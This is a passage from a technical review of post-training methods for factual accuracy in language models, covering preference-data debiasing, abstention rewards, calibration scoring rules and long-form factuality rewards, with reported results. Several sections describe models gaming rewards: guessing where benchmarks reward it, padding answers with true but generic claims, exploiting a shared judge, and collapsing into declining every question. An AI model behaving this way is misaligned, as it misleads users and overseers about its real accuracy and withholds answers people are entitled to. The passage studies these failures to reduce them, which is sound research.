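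$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_i) & \text{if the rejected answer is false} \\ -w \log \sigma(-\beta \Delta_i) & \text{if the rejected answer is right} \end{cases}$$

Let $p$ be the share of the $N$ pairs with a false rejected answer. At the start of training, the $Np$ ordinary pairs each push the style in one direction with strength 1, while the $N(1-p)$ inverted pairs each push it back with strength $w$. The two cancel when $Np = wN(1-p)$, so

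$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Yamamoto and Kawahara illustrate this with two pairs that differ in both fact and style and three that differ only in style. In this example, $p$ is 2/5 and $w$ is 2/3. The table lists some alternatives.

| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Total push on style | Total push on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Train as usual | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Drop them | 2 | 2 |
| Label them at random | 2 on average | 2 |
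| Invert with weight 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
| Invert with weight 2/3 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 |

Dropping the style-only pairs isn't enough, because the factual pairs have the same difference in style, so training on them still shifts the model toward the preferred answers' style. Labeling the style-only pairs at random, as in tie training, doesn't prevent this shift at the start, but it limits how large the shift can become.

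The cancellation depends on three assumptions, and each can fail:

- The factual and style parts must add up. If style and correctness vary together across pairs, style can still gain weight even though its average push is zero.
- The style difference must be the same in every pair. Multiple-choice and free-text answers differ in style, so the two groups need a similar mix of formats, as they had here. Rejected answers also vary widely in length, which breaks the assumption within each group.
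- The model must stay close to where it started. Once the margins move away from zero, pairs no longer have equal influence, so the weight no longer guarantees a balance. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore use a low learning rate and stop early.

The method also needs a judge that can sort the pairs. On the multiple-choice pairs, GPT-5-mini judged only 11 per cent of the rejected answers false when it compared them with the gold answer, but 33 per cent when it also had the source text. The second score also rewards answers for sharing wording with the source, so it doesn't measure only facts. If the judge wrongly passes a false answer, inversion trains the model to give that answer.

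### Results of style-debiased DPO

The model answered 4,609 four-option questions from the QuALITY test without seeing the texts. All the preference methods below used the same data and learning rate. IPO trains the model toward a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one, and SamPO removes the effect of length by scoring the same number of tokens from each answer.

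| Model | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | – | 41.2% |
| After continued pretraining | – | 56.2% |
| + standard DPO | 56.0% | 54.6% |
| + IPO | 55.7% | 46.0% |
| + KTO | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| + SamPO | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| + style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 58.0% |

Standard DPO on only the pairs with false rejected answers reached 56.1 per cent, which fits the prediction that dropping the other pairs is not enough. SamPO's result suggests that length explains part of the problem. But the gain from style-debiased DPO is fairly fragile. Over three training runs, its best accuracy averaged 58.6 per cent, but its final accuracy averaged 56.8, barely above the starting point. At twice the learning rate, accuracy peaked at 56.6 per cent, then fell to 50.6.

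The second test, AToKE, covers facts that change over time. For example, Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and then for Arsenal until 1976, and the model has to name the club he played for in a given period. Accuracy is the average over questions about old and new facts.

| Model | Rejected answers that were right | After continued pretraining | + standard DPO | + style-debiased DPO |
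|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 27% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Standard DPO did the most damage where rejected answers were most often correct, as expected from the gradient argument. This is stronger evidence than the QuALITY result because the effects are large and appear in three model families, though each model had only one training run. Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute the gains to better access to stored facts, partly because the KL penalty limits how much training can change what the model has stored.

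The method changed the style of the model's answers. On QuALITY, the average answer grew from 28 words to 200 at the best point in training, while standard DPO shortened it to 15. After training, the model recalled parts of the story before choosing an option, which may account for some of the gain. Its wrong answers typically gave a coherent but false version of the story, stated as confidently as its correct ones.

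Inverting most of the pairs also made the model less likely to produce the token that ends an answer, because every gold answer ended in the same way. In early runs the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Leaving that token out of the loss reduced the problem, but 14 per cent of the final QuALITY model's answers still ran to the limit. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 2.0 to 2.6 points in all four models trained this way.

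### Correcting pairs that prefer the false answer

In ordinary preference data, the chosen answer can be false and the rejected one true. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) correct such pairs with a method called F-DPO. It labels each answer 0 if it is factual and 1 if it contains a falsehood. If the chosen answer is labeled 1 and the rejected answer 0, the method swaps them. For example, if Sydney was chosen over Canberra as Australia's capital, Canberra becomes the chosen answer. When both answers have the same label, the original preference stands.

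F-DPO also gives more weight to pairs that differ in factuality. With $m$ as the margin and $\Delta h = h_l - h_w$ as the difference between the labels of the rejected and chosen answers after any swap, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(m - \lambda \Delta h)\big)\big]$$

The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 100. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a true-against-false pair starts with $\sigma(-10)$, which is almost zero, so its initial gradient weight is about twice that in standard DPO. The weight wouldn't fall to the standard starting value until $m$ reached 100. The extra weight applies to the whole answer, so it also reinforces any style that goes with the true answers.

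The data came from Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and a language model created more false answers by inserting two or three errors into correct ones. The final set had 45,000 pairs: 20,000 with a true chosen answer and a false rejected one, 15,000 with two true answers, and 10,000 with two false ones. After training, GPT-4o-mini scored new answers for factuality from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of answers that scored below 5.

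| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO increased the share of low-scoring answers in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than standard DPO in every case, though it left Gemma 2 2B slightly worse than before training. Swapping and the extra weight both contributed. For Qwen2.5 14B, swapping alone reduced the share from 8.0 to 3.6 per cent, the extra weight alone reduced it to 3.2, and both together reduced it to 0.8. For Gemma 2 9B, swapping alone worked slightly better than the full method.

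These gains may depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o-mini produced both the training labels and the test scores, so a model could raise its score by learning which answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly. Its labelling instructions also counted vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as false. In one published example, it scored an answer 1 for factuality because the answer encouraged breaking into encrypted systems, and scored a refusal 9. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and human judgments on a sample of answers. That is reassuring about ordinary answers, but the same judge was still used for training and testing.

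F-DPO made little difference on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general instructions, where few answers scored below 5 to begin with. Qwen3 8B, which had improved the most on the main test, got slightly worse, as its share of low-scoring answers rose from 1.7 to 3.0 per cent.

On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy from 50.0 to 58.5 per cent, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2. This test doesn't rely on GPT-4o-mini, but an answer's style can reveal whether it is true. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6 per cent on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* replies that tricks such as picking the odd one out apply when a model sees all the options together, whereas the original scoring compares probabilities computed separately for each answer.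 That protects against this trick, but a model could still score higher by favouring the style of the true answers. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that even in the revised two-option version, a classifier that saw only six surface features of each answer could tell true from false 68.9 per cent of the time.

### Checks on a preference set

Developers can check for these problems before training. The easiest check is to compare the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. The chosen answer is the shorter one in at least 98 per cent of the QuALITY pairs, so a model could fit nearly all of that dataset by learning to be brief. Counting how often the chosen answer is shorter is better than comparing average lengths alone, because a few very long answers can shift the averages and hide the pattern.

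Measuring the share of rejected answers that are true takes more work. The judge should have the source text, since access to it changed the verdicts on QuALITY so much, and people should check a sample. With 200 rejected answers, an estimate of two thirds has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If the share is high, as in the AToKE data for Llama and Qwen, standard DPO is likely to do harm. The same review can also count the chosen answers that are false, which are the ones F-DPO corrects.

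A third check is to train a small classifier to predict the chosen answer from style alone and test it on prompts it has not seen. The features in *Judging by the Cover* are a reasonable starting point: whether the answer opens with a negation, its number of negations, how much it hedges, its word count, its average token length, and how varied its vocabulary is. On a set with equal numbers of each label, guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. A score well above that means a model could learn style in place of facts, but not that it will, because some stylistic cues accompany true answers for good reason. For example, a true answer to a question about a misconception often begins with "No".

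Authorship needs to be tested separately from length, because a judge can learn to favour certain models' writing. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined preferences between model-written descriptions of emotions in videos. A classifier given only the lengths of two descriptions and which models wrote them scored 65.8 out of 100 (weighted F1), about the same as 7-billion-parameter judges trained on the descriptions, with or without the videos. Matching the descriptions by length barely changed this, because the writing still revealed which model had produced it in 99.5 per cent of cases. When the human label went against the model that usually won, the trained judges still chose that model 63 to 80 per cent of the time.

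If style predicts the label too well, developers can remove the pairs that contribute most to the prediction. *Judging by the Cover* did this for the TruthfulQA test, removing 314 of the 790 questions and lowering its classifier's accuracy to 52.2 per cent. Yang and colleagues recommend pairing sources so that each wins equally often. A dataset that pairs gold answers with a model's own doesn't meet that condition, because the gold answer always wins. Inverting the style-only pairs with weight $p/(1-p)$ corrects this by making the two sources' weighted wins equal.

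## Rewarding checked answers and deciding what "I don't know" is worth

A preference pair records that one answer is better than another, but not by how much. Reinforcement learning on checked answers, often with GRPO, gives each sampled answer a numerical reward, which is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The developer also has to choose the reward for "I don't know", which largely determines how often the trained model guesses.

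### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns $r_c$, a wrong one $r_w$ and an abstention $r_a$. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_w$ on average by answering. That beats abstaining when

$$p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

If a right answer earns +1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −1, answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 1/2. The KnowRL method uses +2, +1 and −1, which raises this threshold to 2/3. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining.

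Only the differences between the rewards matter. Adding the same amount to all three doesn't change the threshold, and GRPO cancels the addition when it subtracts the group's average. KnowRL's rewards are therefore equivalent to +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −2 for a wrong answer, so the penalty for a wrong answer is twice the reward for a right one.

Take a model facing 100 questions. It has a 90 per cent chance of being right on 40 of them, 60 per cent on another 30, and 10 per cent on the last 30. If it follows each reward's threshold exactly, it gets these results on average:

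| Reward for right, abstaining, wrong | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 57 | 43 | 0 | 57% |
| +1, 0, −1 | 54 | 16 | 30 | 77% |
| +2, +1, −1 | 36 | 4 | 60 | 90% |

Accuracy on attempted questions rises from 57 to 90 per cent, although the model's knowledge is the same in every row. Each reward also gives its own policy the highest score. Under +1, 0, −1 the three policies score 14, 38 and 32 points, while under KnowRL's reward they score 71, 122 and 128.

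The best policy depends on how much harm an error does. Moving from the second row to the third loses 18 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones, which makes sense for drug doses but not for a pub quiz.

### Why common tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models use the scoring in the first row. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a main reason why models still state falsehoods after post-training. They compare models to students who fill in every blank on an exam because a blank earns nothing. If two models know the same things, the one that always guesses gets a higher score than the one that admits uncertainty.

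Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks used in popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" could still score below an answer with invented details. Developers choose training data, methods and final models partly by such scores, so the benchmarks can encourage guessing even if none of their questions appear in training. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that another specialised test of false statements would help much while the main tests still favour guessing.

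The other half of their argument explains why pretraining leaves so many gaps for post-training to deal with. In a simplified setting with arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This extends earlier work by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no semantic notion of truth and counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents can produce it. The argument about test scores doesn't depend on that definition.

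The 2025 paper proposes stating the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above $t$, the stated penalty for a wrong answer would be $t/(1-t)$ points, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 3 points (the paper mistakenly gives 2).

In a later version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call such questions "open rubrics" and add experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the other 63.2 per cent, so it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy. When the instructions said that only right answers counted and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini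 scored 21.8 per cent and o4-mini 20.2, which suggests that GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come mostly from declining to guess.

They also had four larger models answer each question twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. The net score below subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and both scores are averages per question.

| Model | Accuracy without → with safeguard | Net score without → with safeguard |
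|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. But when the rubric was stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence, because there the researchers replaced abstention with a step that picks the better of the two answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

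Kalai and colleagues raise some objections themselves. Real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model could abstain sensibly when a test states one and still guess in ordinary conversation. Sorting answers into right, wrong and declined also leaves out useful replies such as "I would guess 1953". Their argument shows that an incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, calls the problem "industry-wide" in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*. Yet GPT-5-mini declined most of SimpleQA while accuracy still dominated the leaderboards, so developers can evidently train against the incentive if they accept a lower score.

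### Training with a three-way reward

The effect of the scoring rule is easier to isolate in training, where researchers can change the reward and keep everything else the same. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two rewards for training models with GRPO. The binary reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, while the three-way reward gave 0 for "I don't know".

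If the model samples one wrong answer and one "I don't know" for a question, the binary reward gives both −1. Both scores equal the group's average, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either response. The three-way reward gives the abstention 0, which is above average, so GRPO makes it more likely. If the group also contains enough right answers, the average rises above zero and GRPO makes the abstention less likely.

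The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four question sets, when the model had no documents to consult.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Supervised, known answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| Supervised, with "I don't know" targets | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
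| GRPO, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

With the binary reward, the model gave more right answers but stopped abstaining. Other tests are needed to tell whether it learned new facts or got better at recalling ones it already knew. The three-way reward kept nearly all of the original right answers and removed more than half of the wrong ones, so most of the benefit for this model came from declining questions it would have got wrong.

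The supervised model was trained with R-Tuning, which here meant using "I don't know" as the target wherever none of 256 sampled answers was right. It declined almost as often as the model with the three-way reward, but when it did answer, it was right no more often than the untrained model, so it had apparently learned to abstain but not when to do so. R-Tuning worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, where it raised accuracy on attempted questions from 27 to 46 per cent, though the three-way reward raised it to 59.

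The abstract's headline figures come from a different setting, in which the model could read retrieved documents. On the CRAG question set, wrong answers fell from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent. Right answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent, perhaps because training improved the model's use of the documents.

### When a model stops answering

A three-way reward can also teach a model to decline nearly everything. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this in *KARL* when they trained models on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. In some runs, the models learned to abstain on every question. Once a model does this, all the answers in a group earn the same reward, so GRPO provides no training signal and the model keeps abstaining.

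The cause is how GRPO treats hard questions. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If six of eight attempts are wrong and two abstain, the abstentions score 1.73 standard deviations above the average. Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't help here, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Even if abstaining earns −0.99 and a wrong answer earns −1, the abstentions still score 1.73. These groups outnumber the other kinds that influence abstention, so the model learns to abstain before it has had much practice at producing right answers.

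Gao and colleagues replace the fixed reward with one that depends on the group. If at least one attempt is right, they treat the question as within the model's reach, and both errors and abstentions get −1. If none is right, abstaining gets +1 and a wrong answer −1. Training then has two stages:

1. Some of the questions use a binary reward of 1 or 0, and the rest use the group-dependent one. On the binary questions, a group of errors and abstentions all gets 0, so it can't push the model towards abstaining.
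2. All the questions use the group-dependent reward, which turns the errors that persist into abstentions.

This reward also lowers the confidence at which answering pays. Suppose a group has eight attempts and the other seven all give answers. Abstaining earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, so its average reward is $2(1-p)^7 - 1$, compared with $2p - 1$ for answering. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, answering pays once $p$ exceeds about 20 per cent, rather than 50. One would expect the method to give more right answers than the fixed reward and also more wrong ones, and it did. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions:

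| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

If an error loses as many points as a right answer gains, KARL scores higher than the fixed reward, with 26.0 points per 100 questions against 23.4. If an error loses twice as many, the fixed reward scores higher, at 11.9 to KARL's 9.3. KARL's advantage was larger on BioASQ, a biomedical set that the model hadn't trained on, where it got 57.7 per cent right and the fixed reward got 39.0.

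The fixed reward hurt Qwen2.5 7B more. The model declined to answer 83 per cent of Natural Questions and got only 11.9 per cent right, about half its score before training. In Wei and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, their Qwen model's score only fell from 27.7 to 23.5 per cent. The severity of the problem seems to depend on details of the training set-up as well as on the reward.

### Tuning the reward for abstaining

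In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The thresholds below come from the formula above.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / declined |
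|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The first row matches the formula. A blind guess among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so at a threshold of 25 per cent abstaining never beats guessing, and neither model abstained. As the threshold rose, Qwen declined more questions. Granite went from declining none to declining every question, even though at a reward of 0 it had been right on about 70 per cent of those it attempted. A model that followed the 65 per cent threshold should have kept answering some questions, so this looks like the collapse that Gao and colleagues describe. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough, but this hardly affects a swing that large.

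The opposite failure occurred on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite abstained on only 0.03 per cent of these before training, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce, and the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues also tried adding a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, in which a random 30 per cent of the targets were "I don't know". The resulting model declined 39 per cent of the problems, got 35 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong. Without the extra round, the model got 66 per cent right and 34 per cent wrong. The extra round therefore reduced wrong answers as a share of all problems, but raised them from 34 to 43 per cent of the problems the model attempted.

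A developer can also vary the incentive to abstain from question to question. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimate $\hat{p}$, the share of attempted answers in a group that are right, and add $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the GRPO score of each abstention. This encourages abstaining on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. A fixed threshold already separates hard questions from easy ones, although they object that a fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult. Their adjustment leaves the break-even point at 50 per cent and mainly strengthens the incentives on either side of it. The benefit was small. In a single training run, the adjusted version balanced correct and needless abstentions better than the fixed reward on 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, a test of whether models decline when they should.

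Pan and colleagues also describe a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a risk level $t$ and the reward for abstaining becomes $2t - 1$. Putting that reward into the formula gives a threshold of $t$, so a user could in principle set a higher threshold for medical questions than for trivia with the same model.

### Rewarding specific answers

A model can also avoid errors by being vague. "Barack Obama was born in the United States" is true, but less useful than naming Honolulu. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) ranks the correct answers to each question from most to least informative and gives a correct answer at level $j$ a reward of $1/\sqrt{j}$. Abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. If the hospital where he was born is level 1, Honolulu level 2 and the United States level 3, they earn 1, 0.71 and 0.58.

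Suppose the model is 98 per cent sure of the country. Naming it earns about 0.55 on average. The more detailed answer, Honolulu, earns more only if the model is at least 91 per cent sure of the city.

Cohen and colleagues first fine-tuned each model to give a more informative answer when it had been right but vague, and to abstain when it had been wrong. They then mostly used DPO, because PPO gave similar results on the one small model where they tried it. The reward determined which answer DPO trained the model to prefer. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Precision here means the share of attempted answers that are right, and recall means the share of all questions the model gets right.

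| Question set | Precision before → after | Recall before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 53.5% → 70.1% | 53.5% → 47.2% |
| PopQA | 38.5% → 65.5% | 38.5% → 35.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 34.9% → 59.4% | 34.9% → 26.2% |
| Natural Questions | 28.9% → 61.7% | 28.9% → 21.5% |

Cohen and colleagues call the losses in recall minor. That is fair for PopQA, but on Natural Questions the model lost a quarter of its right answers, while its wrong answers fell from 71 per cent of all questions to about 13 per cent. Most people would probably accept that trade, though the drop in wrong answers again comes mainly from the model declining to answer.

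In a sample of 200 errors that remained after training, the original model had also been wrong in 84 per cent of cases. In another 13 per cent, the trained model's answer was much longer than the original's, and Cohen and colleagues suspect the trained model had learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness.

### Rewarding honest confidence

All these rewards build a threshold into the model. Another approach is to have the model give both an answer and a confidence, and let whoever uses it set the threshold. The difficulty is designing a reward that is highest when the model states its confidence honestly. Suppose a model that states confidence $q$ gets a reward of $q$ when it is right and $-q$ when it is wrong. If its probability of being right is $p$, its average reward is $q(2p - 1)$, so whenever $p$ is above 50 per cent it does best by claiming to be certain.

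A proper scoring rule avoids this, because the best average score goes to a forecaster who states the true probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use one called the Brier score in a method named RLCR. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer with confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

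$$p\big[1 - (1-q)^2\big] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so for any answer, the model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average by stating 0.6, but only 0.20 by claiming certainty. With an honest $q$, the average reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

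Some proper scoring rules can make a deliberately false answer score better than an honest attempt. The logarithmic rule adds $\log q$ after a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ after a wrong one. With the point for correctness included, a model that has a 60 per cent chance of being right and honestly reports $q = 0.6$ would average −0.07. If it instead gave an answer it knew to be false and reported confidence 0, it would earn exactly 0. Under the Brier version, the false answer also earns 0, but an honest attempt with any chance of being right earns more on average. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules can work too if their penalties are bounded.

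They trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples to create uncertainty. The binary reward gave 63.0 per cent accuracy with an expected calibration error of 0.37. RLCR reduced the calibration error to 0.03 while lowering accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, to 62.1 per cent.

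On six other question sets, the binary reward made calibration slightly worse than in the base model, with an error of 0.46 against 0.40. RLCR reduced the error to 0.21, which is still too large for a user to take a stated confidence of "70 per cent" literally on unfamiliar topics. A separate classifier, trained to predict when the binary-reward model was right, reached 0.24, but it requires running a second large model.

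If the model from the 100-question example reported its confidence accurately, its users could get the results in any of the table's three rows without retraining it, but they would have to read the reported confidence and act on it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only false answers, each with a confidence of 0, and still be perfectly calibrated. In many applications it would be better to withhold such answers.

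### A reward for long answers

Training models to reason about problems with a single known answer may not help them write factual biographies, which have no such answer to match. Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models on six sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. Both had lower average factual precision than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.7 per cent, compared with 55.0 for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ 32B scored 38.3 per cent, compared with 51.4 for Qwen 2.5 32B. They suspect that this is because reinforcement learning for reasoning has concentrated on mathematics and code.

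They therefore designed a reward for long answers. VeriScore, an automatic checker, splits an answer into claims and checks each one against Google results. If it finds $T$ claims and supports $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. The first term is close to factual precision. Precision alone favours short answers, so the second term rewards each additional true claim, with diminishing returns. An answer can still score well on both terms by being long and accurate but off topic. In an early run, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" with one sentence identifying him as an immigration lawyer, followed by a long series of correct facts about immigration law. To discourage this, the third term adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than one from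 the original model.

Like the rewards for short answers, this one implies a confidence threshold. Adding a claim with probability $p$ of being true raises the first term on average when

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

Adding a claim to a biography with 15 supported claims out of 20 raises the expected reward only if the model is more than 71 per cent sure of the claim. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 63 per cent, so a stronger reward for detail should produce more false claims as well as more true ones. For an empty answer the threshold is zero, so adding a claim always raises the expected reward.

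The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, which is far too slow when every training step needs new scores. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel on 32 H100 processors. They then used GRPO to train the same fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that they started from in their DPO experiment, using 4,000 prompts with four answers to each. The table shows averages over the six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

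| Reward | Precision | True claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu$ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.01, $\mu$ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
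| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.1, $\mu$ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed, although Chen and colleagues had feared it would. The reason may be the $+1$ in the denominator, which they included to avoid dividing by zero. With it, a single true claim scores only 0.5, while ten true claims score 0.91. When nothing checked relevance, the reward for detail produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate, because the model padded its answers with true but general statements.

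The main published model was trained with a reward for precision and relevance. The weight on detail, $\lambda$, was set to zero, so the headline results don't reflect that term. The model's precision was 23 points higher than the original model's, and it made 23 per cent more true claims. The paper's DPO model reached nearly the same precision, so the new reward's main advantage is that the answers stayed useful.

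The largest gain came on the hard prompts of the FACTORY test, where precision rose from 22 to 55 per cent and true claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. This was also the only one of the six sets where GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not, which suggests some of the extra claims were still padding.

Chen and colleagues used different language models in testing than in training to check claims and judge relevance, which makes it less likely that the model learned one judge's quirks. But both stages used VeriScore's method of splitting answers into claims and searching for evidence, and nobody checked the answers by hand. At about $4 per answer, checking 100 answers from each of two models would cost about $800. The researchers describe human checking as too expensive, but this is a small amount for a project that used 72 H100 processors during training.

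## Measuring and limiting confident errors

People could act on a model's confident answers and check the rest if its confidence were a good guide to its accuracy. Confident errors make this unsafe because they look the same as confident answers that are correct. Recent studies find that post-training makes confident errors more common, but they differ on which part of post-training is responsible.

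### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for at least three quantities, and a model can be high on one and low on another. The first is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. Readers don't see this probability, but a program with access to it can use it to filter answers. The second is stated confidence, which is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "8 out of 10". The third is assertiveness, or how certain the prose sounds. Training on ratings from people who prefer assertive text can increase assertiveness without changing the other two. For example, a model could write "I think it's Saskatoon" and still give the word "Saskatoon" a probability of 0.99.

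The best-known early evidence is a calibration chart in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which compared the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers with its accuracy. The two matched closely before post-training but not after it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the problem persists because developers optimise what they measure and rarely measure calibration.

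Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pretraining should produce calibrated models. They measure confidence as the share of a model's sampled answers that agree with its most common one. Suppose this share is 70 per cent on some set of questions, but the most common answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. The model could then reduce its pretraining loss by moving some probability to other answers. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. Preference training and reinforcement learning optimise different objectives, so they don't provide this correction. In tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but post-trained models were not reliably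 so.

### The Alignment Paradox

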